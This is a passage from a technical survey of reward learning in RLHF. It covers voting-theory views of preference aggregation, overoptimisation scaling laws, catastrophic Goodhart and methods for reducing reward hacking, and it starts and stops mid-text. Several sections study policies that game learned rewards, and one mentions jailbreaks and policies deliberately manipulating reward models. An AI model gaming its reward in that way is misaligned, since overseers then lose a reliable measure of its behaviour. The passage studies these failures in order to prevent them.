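A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, and therefore a higher predicted average if a comparison with itself counts as a tie. The order of the rewards must therefore match the order of the observed averages. This is the order produced by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for RLHF with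 annotators who disagree.

The proof requires that pairs are sampled evenly and that each response has its own separate reward. In Duchi and colleagues' example, some pairs came up far more often than others, and fitting with the log loss gave a different order from wins minus losses. When every pair is compared equally often, the two orders always agree.

Data cleaning can also change the winner. Some developers send each pair to several annotators and keep only the majority's choice. A reward fitted to those labels with the log loss ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A would then come first.

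### Is the compromise the right answer?

Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. Defenders of the Borda count say its main merit is that it favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that please a narrow majority and annoy everyone else. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, because a distinctive answer with strong supporters and strong opponents loses to one that nobody minds.

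Which side is right in a given case depends on how much people care. If everyone values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and the majority values B at u, then A is worth 0.6 on average and B is worth 0.4 + 0.6u. B is therefore better if u is above one third, but the rankings are the same whatever u is.

The noise in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, but not enough to determine the average reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that no algorithm can reliably recover a population's mean reward from pooled comparisons, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data. Suppose 60% of all choices favour A over B. A's reward might exceed B's by 0.41 for everyone. Or half the population might choose A almost every time while the other half chooses B 80% of the time, which corresponds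 to a gap of −1.39. The first half's gap could be 10 or 100 with almost no effect on the data, so the average gap could be about 4 or about 49.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who need it. The reward model cannot score responses differently for the two groups because it has no information about income.

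The same problem arises if a developer mixes labels collected under different instructions. In Anthropic's preference dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's input doesn't indicate which instruction applied.

The Borda result also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the 60–40 example, people who favour A can falsely report that they prefer C to B. If more than a third of them do, B's average win rate falls below 60% and A gets the highest reward.

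If people gave numerical scores on a common scale, least-squares regression would recover the average score despite the hidden context. When people compare responses instead, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each response. A wide spread can indicate that the input leaves out relevant context. On Anthropic's data, their method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without any information about the two sets of instructions. They then penalised responses with a wide spread, which made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Someone still has to decide whose view should prevail when people disagree.

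### Near-duplicate responses

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose the example also includes three close paraphrases of A, and people split evenly between any two versions of A. Each version of A now wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A overtakes B although nobody's opinion has changed. This is likely with language models, because they often express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

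Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard log loss, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust to such approximate clones. They instead weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by both responses' weights. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the four versions of A share one third between them, and B comes first again. In a test with language models as annotators, adding clones changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

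The guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance. The weights also have the opposite effect to NormBT's, so they suit data in which similar responses are mostly redundant copies.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judged losses by two requirements from voting theory:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it must rank higher.
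- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it must do so.

The log loss fails the second requirement in the 60–40 example, where the majority ranks the responses A, B, C. It meets the first as long as each response can have its own reward, because a response that everyone prefers to another is chosen over any third response at least as often as the other is.

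Real reward models cannot set each reward freely. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which multiply a fixed list of features by learned weights, as the last layer of a typical reward model does. They proved that minimising any of the usual convex losses, including the log, hinge, exponential and squared losses, can violate both requirements in such models. Switching between these losses therefore does not restore the guarantee.

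A small example based on their proof shows how unanimity fails. Responses A, B and C have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A 60% majority gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 4. The other 40% give the first a weight of −1 and ignore the second. A fourth response, D, has the features (−0.01, 0.005). Everyone prefers D to C, the majority because D has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. With equal numbers of comparisons, minimizing the log loss gives weights of about 0.2 and 0.1, so D gets a slightly lower reward than C. The unanimous pair hardly affects these weights because its features differ much less than those of the other pairs.

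C and D are nearly identical here, so the mistake would barely affect users. The theorem shows that reward models are not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences, but it does not show that real ones often overrule strong unanimous preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the unanimity failure beyond linear models to richer families of reward models.

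Replacing individual choices with majority choices in the loss ensures majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule based only on majority choices can ensure Pareto optimality, so they built a different rule that meets both requirements. It first rules out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Then, among the responses that some linear reward could put first, it gives first place to the one that beats the most rivals by majority. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier choices fixed. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, checks which placements are possible.

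The rule requires the majority's choice on every pair, which a developer would have to estimate from samples. It also produces only a ranking, so a developer training with a KL penalty would still have to choose the reward gaps. In later work, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model to study what is lost by imposing the two requirements, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines a setting with distances between the alternatives.

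### How much average welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how far a trained policy can fall short of the one that is best for users on average. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring X to Y with probability σ(k × (value of X − value of Y)). People choose more reliably when k is higher. At k = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value its policy achieves.

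Some loss is unavoidable. Let k be 5, and suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time because it cares so little. Every comparison therefore comes out at about 50–50. The special response is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but comparisons pooled from different users contain no sign of this. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

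(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

which is about 2.5 at k = 5.

Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4 at k = 5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with k. Suppose k is 10 and nearly everyone values response Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. If almost all comparisons involve Z, Y beats Z about 2.5 times in 10,000 and X beats Z about 2.2 times, so Y gets a higher reward than X, even though X is worth 500 times as much on average. This does no harm if the policy can produce Z. But if the starting policy almost never produces Z, the KL limit can keep Z rare, and training then moves probability from X to Y.

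The construction depends on annotators comparing a very different mix of responses from the one the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match. A developer can reduce this particular risk by collecting comparisons of the starting policy's own responses.

They also show that Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. This method trains a policy without fitting a reward to each response. On average, people prefer the policy's responses at least half the time to those of any other allowed policy. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy spreads its probability over several responses. A better worst-case guarantee does not mean a better result every time. In the 60–40 example, the policy would always give A, even if the majority liked B almost as much.

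Collecting more information from each person can reveal differences in preference that a new loss cannot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of preference in a population. A developer can use this approach only if the dataset records which labels came from the same person.

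### When people miss the difference

Two responses can split the vote because they are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The log loss learns a small reward gap in both cases. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the second case by writing the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = d + m × (true reward gap).

The true gap is the gap people would report after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier m is near zero when the difference is hard to see, and d covers habits such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format.

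If m is the same for every pair and d is zero, inattention only rescales the rewards. Trouble starts when m varies. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and d is zero. People find the difference between B and C easy to see but the differences involving A hard to see, so the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small number. Every majority is correct. With equal numbers of comparisons and C's reward set to 0, the conditions for the minimum are approximately

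2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε.

The solution is r(A) = 8ε/3 and r(B) = 10ε/3, so the reward model ranks B above A, although A is the best response. This happens because B's wide margin over C raises its reward more than A's two narrow margins raise A's.

This is the Borda effect again. At ε = 0.4, where Xing finds the same order, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival and B beats C 88% of the time. In the 60–40 example, A also won 60% of its comparisons with each rival, and B always beat C. People disagreed in that example and B was a defensible compromise, whereas here everyone would choose A on reflection. The pooled choices are similar in the two cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

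More labels of the same kind do not help. Xing proved that if d can vary freely between pairs, any set of rewards can explain any set of choice probabilities. Even when the multiplier is known, weak attention makes labels much less informative. If the true gap between two responses is 1, identifying the better one with an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 4 labels at m = 1 and at least 325 at m = 0.1.

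Xing proposes improving the measurement by helping annotators notice important differences and recording how they reach a decision. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The sensitivity of their choices to the true difference varied sixfold between people. They took an average of 2.2 seconds to respond when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time revealed a little about the size of the difference, while a single choice revealed almost nothing. This was a visual task, so response times may not reveal as much when people compare chatbot answers, but annotation platforms could record them cheaply.

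For the same reason, the relabelling test suggested for NormBT has limits. If several people disagree about a pair of similar responses, the difference may be unimportant, or everyone may have checked too quickly. For pairs that matter to safety, a developer should have someone examine the responses carefully before treating an even split as a tie.

### How far the data depart from a single reward

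A developer can test whether any set of rewards fits the choices by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. If rewards fit, each log-odds value equals a reward gap, and the gaps add up to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. In Xing's example at ε = 0.4, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2 and −0.4, which add up to 2, so no rewards can reproduce them, even though the majority preferences form a clear order.

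Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this sum to measure how failure of the Bradley–Terry assumption limits DPO. Their triangle-curl, I, is the average of the squared sum over random triples of responses to the same prompt. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They prove that the lowest log loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible for any predictor by at most

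(error from the limited network) + I/24.

A larger network can shrink the first term but not the second. If no preference is close to unanimous and the scores are bounded, the excess loss also has a lower limit proportional to I. The limit comes from giving each response a single score, so it applies equally to a separate reward model trained with the log loss.

The fitted rewards can rank responses wrongly even when the excess loss is small. In Xing's example, the best-fitting rewards put the wrong response first, but they raise the average log loss by at most 0.056 per comparison, from about 0.57. Wills and colleagues bound how often DPO raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the starting policy. They caution that this does not guarantee better output.

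Real data depart at least slightly from what a single score per model would predict. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds unexplained. Random voting noise alone would leave 2.5% on average, and a figure as high as 4.2% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The misfit added only about 0.003 bits per vote to the loss, and it was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes cover many prompts and people, so either disagreement or inattention could explain the misfit.

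Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of triangle-curl to future work, but a rough check is already possible. With 100 independent labels on each pair in Xing's example, the standard error of the sum would be about 0.4, so a sum of 2 would be about five standard errors from zero. A developer would usually have to collect these labels specially.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

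The usual model also assumes that annotators comparing short clips of a robot's behaviour add up the reward in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers the possibility that people instead judge by regret, meaning how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, but the first has no regret and the second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to return. Most people would prefer the first clip. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human choices better than summed reward did.

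If people judge by regret, minimising the log loss yields an approximation of the optimal advantage function. This function measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same situation, so the best action always scores zero. A policy that used it correctly would take the highest-scoring action each time. Developers who mistake it for a reward train the policy to maximise its total over many steps instead.

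If the fit is perfect, the mistake is harmless because both approaches lead to the same best policies. Learning can also be faster, since each action's score already reflects its long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why the standard method works despite its poor model of human choice.

When the fit is imperfect, small errors add up. If the best action scores 0.1 instead of 0 at every step, a robot can earn an unlimited total by going in circles and never finishing. If the best action always scores slightly below zero, the robot gains by ending the task as soon as possible, whether or not it has succeeded. Across 1,080 runs in small simulated worlds, the two ways of using the function gave different results in 75, and this explanation correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The simulated annotators always judged by regret, so the experiment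 tested the consequences of the mistake, not how people choose. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, where every further step earns nothing, brought the best action's score closer to zero, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Chatbot training mostly avoids this error because it treats each response as a complete task and does not add scores across a conversation. Ignoring later turns is an arbitrary shortcut under the usual interpretation, but it is correct if people judge by regret, because their choices already take those turns into account. A developer who adds the same scores over a long conversation, or over the many steps of an agent's task, is exposed to the error and may train the policy to stop too early or to keep going for no reason.

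## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward

A reward model that fits the data well can still overrate some responses, and training a policy against it makes those responses more likely. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, one badly wrong score ruined the policy.

Milder errors also make the learned reward overstate how good the chosen response is. Suppose each response's learned reward is its true reward plus an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a system generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, that response's learned reward will be about 2.5 above average. Half of that is error, so its true reward is 1.25 above average. With 1,000 responses, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between them grows, but the true reward keeps rising. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get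 worse as the policy moves away from the training data, as when a reward model keeps giving longer responses higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose score they called the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

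They optimised in two ways: PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The a term describes the early improvement and the b term the later decline. The gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the best-of-n curve, and at about 7.4 times under the PPO curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

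Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also calculated the benefit of collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model during training. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and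 colleagues did not test.

The gold reward model stands in for human judgment, so the study doesn't cover cases where people choose responses that only appear to give them what they want. Gao and colleagues also expected the curves to stop holding if policies became able to deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### How later studies extended the curves

DPO can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall in win rate than for this exact formula. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimisation.

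Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for the highest true reward a policy can reach. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can then gain at most σ√(2K). The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2M. Together, the limits are

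gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt.

The second limit grows slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in proportion to log(pM), because moving the policy further would require information that the comparisons don't contain.

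The independence assumption is unrealistic because reward models generalise between similar responses, so the case for the rule rests mainly on experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself only 57.1%. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but it does not show which of the first two formulas is right. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the two larger reward models. None of the experiments trained a policy; the researchers instead imitated training with a KL penalty by reweighting responses from the starting policy.

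### When the errors have heavy tails

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when such a penalty can protect the true reward. They write the learned reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and show that this depends on how often the starting policy gives responses with extreme errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. A normally distributed error is light-tailed.

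Consider a policy that copies the starting policy except that, with probability 10/t, it gives a response with a learned reward of about t. This raises the average learned reward by about 10. If the starting policy gives such a response with probability P(t), the KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × log((10/t) / P(t)).

| Reward of the rare response, t | How often the policy gives it | KL if P(t) = 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if P(t) = exp(−t) (light tail) |
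|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00016 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 units of learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. It behaves like the starting policy 99.999% of the time, so the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. With the light tail, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10.

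The penalty works much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor changes only the distribution of the errors, so the policy earns as much true reward as it would if the reward model made no errors. This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite, and for a heavy-tailed error that average is infinite at every β. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β raises the average true reward without limit.

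It is a strong assumption that the error in the learned reward is independent of the true reward. If padding an answer raises its learned reward but makes the answer worse, the error rises as the true reward falls. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that real errors often behave this way. The heavy-tailed result is also limited, because it proves only that bad policies with high penalised reward exist, and training might find a better one.

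To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores were roughly normal. On random text, the smaller one's scores were also roughly normal, while the larger one's were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger reward model would score as highly as possible. The best text they found scored about 1.9 above average, but the chat model was so unlikely to produce it that making it do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, though that doesn't guarantee that their errors are light-tailed too.

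A loss that permits very large gaps doesn't necessarily create heavy tails. Multiplying every reward by 5, for example, leaves a light tail light. The adaptive loss can enlarge some gaps, but only by up to a fixed factor, so it also leaves light tails light for the pairs it fits. To create a heavy tail, a loss would have to stretch the largest gaps far more than the smaller ones, as taking the exponential of normally distributed rewards does. But a large error can do serious damage even if the tail is light. At β = 0.5, overrating a response by 2 multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by about 55. If the loss stretches that error to 10, the multiplier becomes about 485 million. A developer who adopts a loss with larger gaps should therefore retune β and check the highest-scoring responses by hand.

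### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Rewards can also be too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variance of the learned reward across the policy's own responses. This variance is half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn from the policy. If it is low, all the likely responses score about the same, so training does little to favour one over another.

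Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the responses correctly, but the second moves the policy 50 times more slowly at first. Developers can fix this by rescaling the rewards, and many routinely do. Rescaling helps less if the large differences in reward are between the wrong responses. For example, a reward model might rank every pair correctly but give −1 to gibberish and between 0.98 and 1 to everything the policy is likely to produce, which would provide almost no guidance.

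Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and they showed that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly during training. They then proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The second proof covers only simple policies that store a separate number for each response, and both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

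The reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that trains one policy well may train another slowly. A loss that shrinks the reward gaps between responses of similar quality may filter out noise, but if most of a policy's likely responses are similar in quality, it also removes much of the signal. Training may then end long before it reaches the best policy under the KL penalty.

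### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Since speed matters, some wrong rewards can help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classified errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. Their analysis uses the advantage of a response, which is its reward minus the average reward of the policy's current responses. In the simplest case, training changes the log-probability of a response, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, at a rate of

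(probability of the response) × (its advantage).

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and 79 bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. The average reward is −0.62. The best response has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42, but training pushes the mediocre one up more than 17 times as strongly because the policy produces it 20 times as often. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of the best response falls. Later, when the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best response is very rare, so training nearly stops.

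Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1. The best response is then the only one with a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start, which makes the error beneficial. Shang and colleagues proved that the error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough. If the best response has starting probability p₀, the time to reach it is at most about 1/p₀ with the error and at least about p₀ to the power −14/13 without it. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ by only a factor of 10 when p₀ is one in ten trillion, so the theorem guarantees a modest proportional saving in realistic cases. Their simulations also showed longer delays as the best response became rarer.

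The other errors fall into two groups:

- **Harmful errors** include overrating a bad response so much that it beats the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Giving a common bad response a mediocre reward can also do harm, because the policy may get stuck on it.
- **Benign errors** have little effect. They include wrong rewards that are still below the policy's starting average, unless the response is actually the best one, and wrong rewards for responses that the policy almost never gives.

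An error on a rare response may be benign in a short training run but harmful in a long one. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed training time, and the longer that time, the rarer the response must be. If their measure of the size of a response's features is at most 1, each extra unit of time makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller. The length of training explains why the guarantee seems to conflict with the worst-case results that Lukas summarised, in which a rare harmful response ruins the policy.

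The theory simplifies training to a single prompt, exact gradients, and a policy that scores responses using fixed features. The main theorem also assumes that learning about one response has no direct effect on the others. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, making one more likely also helps the other, and the trap may disappear.

An experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model supports the idea of a trap. Each prompt included two formatting rules, and the researchers compared giving half credit for each rule followed with giving credit only when both were followed. When one rule was much easier at the start, half credit sometimes led the policy to learn only that rule, while all-or-nothing credit taught it both. In some other cases, half credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed.

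Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a measure for reward models. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an example as correct if the preferred response outscores every rejected one. Their harm-aware accuracy also counts an example as correct if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since training would rarely make them more likely. Estimating that average requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

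They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Another reward model supplied the rewards they treated as true. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. Giving more weight to likely responses did not consistently help. Harm-aware accuracy is an easy improvement, but a developer who relied on it alone would often choose the wrong reward model.

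### Pessimistic reward models

One way to prevent reward hacking is to lower the reward of any response that the data do not support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first fit an ordinary reward model and then adjust it to minimise

(average reward of its best-of-n policy − average reward of a reference policy) + w × log loss.

The best-of-n policy quickly finds responses that the current reward model may overrate. The first part of the objective lowers the rewards the model gives them. The log loss keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons, and w sets the balance between these two terms.

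They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies and reward models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the generated summaries with human-written ones. With n = 64 and no further training, the pessimistic reward model raised the best-of-n win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The table shows the win rates after PPO.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
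|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Training on the ordinary reward without a penalty made the policy collapse, but pessimism prevented this. The pessimistic policy moved far from its starting point, to a KL divergence of 114, and still wrote good summaries. The ordinary reward with a penalty did almost as well, at a divergence of only 9.2. Pessimism had a clearer advantage on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a penalty.

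Xu and colleagues also proved that the method does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that all rewards lie between −R and R. The error bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², which is about 14 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5, so the guarantee is weak unless rewards are small or the dataset is very large. The main practical drawback is an extra training stage that generates and scores up to 64 responses for each prompt.

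### Bayesian non-negative rewards

A reward model may instead overrate responses because it has learned to reward superficial features such as length. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight that is the same for all responses. Neither the features nor the weights can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each of them, and training minimises

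average log loss + η × (KL divergence of these distributions from their priors).

The priors favour values near zero, so the model should rely on only a few features and not on weak or accidental patterns. The number η sets how strongly the priors favour these values.

With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter network, the method raised accuracy on new pairs from 68.8% to 74.2% and average accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 72.5%. On a test set whose rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that was already strong improved much less, from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench.

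After PPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score across eight benchmarks rose from 67.5 to 75.0, mostly because of large gains on two tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge. A second model's average rose only from 62.1 to 62.3, and four of the five rival reward models led to higher averages. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores, which don't match the gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points reported in the published summary.

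Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from Llama before and after training. On average, they preferred the trained version 51% of the time and the original 31% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. This shows that the training helped, but an ordinary reward model might have helped as much. The method adds few parameters and very little computation, though developers have to tune η. Non-negative rewards have no upper limit, so any protection against extreme scores must come from the priors.

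### Checking the sign of the advantage

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change how training uses its scores. The sign of a response's advantage decides whether an update makes that response more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse this sign. For several responses to the same prompt, this distance is

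radius = |advantage| / (distance of the response's internal representation from the group's average).

They then multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, which gives the worst value the advantage could take if the weights were wrong by up to ε. Suppose the advantage is 0.5 and the representation is 2 units from the average, so the radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the update keeps 60% of its strength. With ε = 0.5, the multiplier is −1, so the update is reversed at full strength. The researchers choose ε so that a fixed share of the updates in each batch is reversed. In one set of experiments, that share was 40%.

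The table shows win rates against human-written reference answers. The judge was either a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, depending on the size of the policy.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Adjusted advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
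| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The method helped most where ordinary training did badly, including both cases where ordinary training left the policy worse than it started. It did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy write summaries, a task where a rival method reached 78.3%. In the first row, even stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a lower gold reward than the method did. The benefit shrank as the researchers trained the reward model on more comparisons.

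An update took about as long as usual, 7.47 seconds compared with 7.54. The method still needs a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed both with and without the adjustment when the penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the same judge that measured success, and a developer would need a similar source of reliable judgments to do the same.

### Bounded rewards

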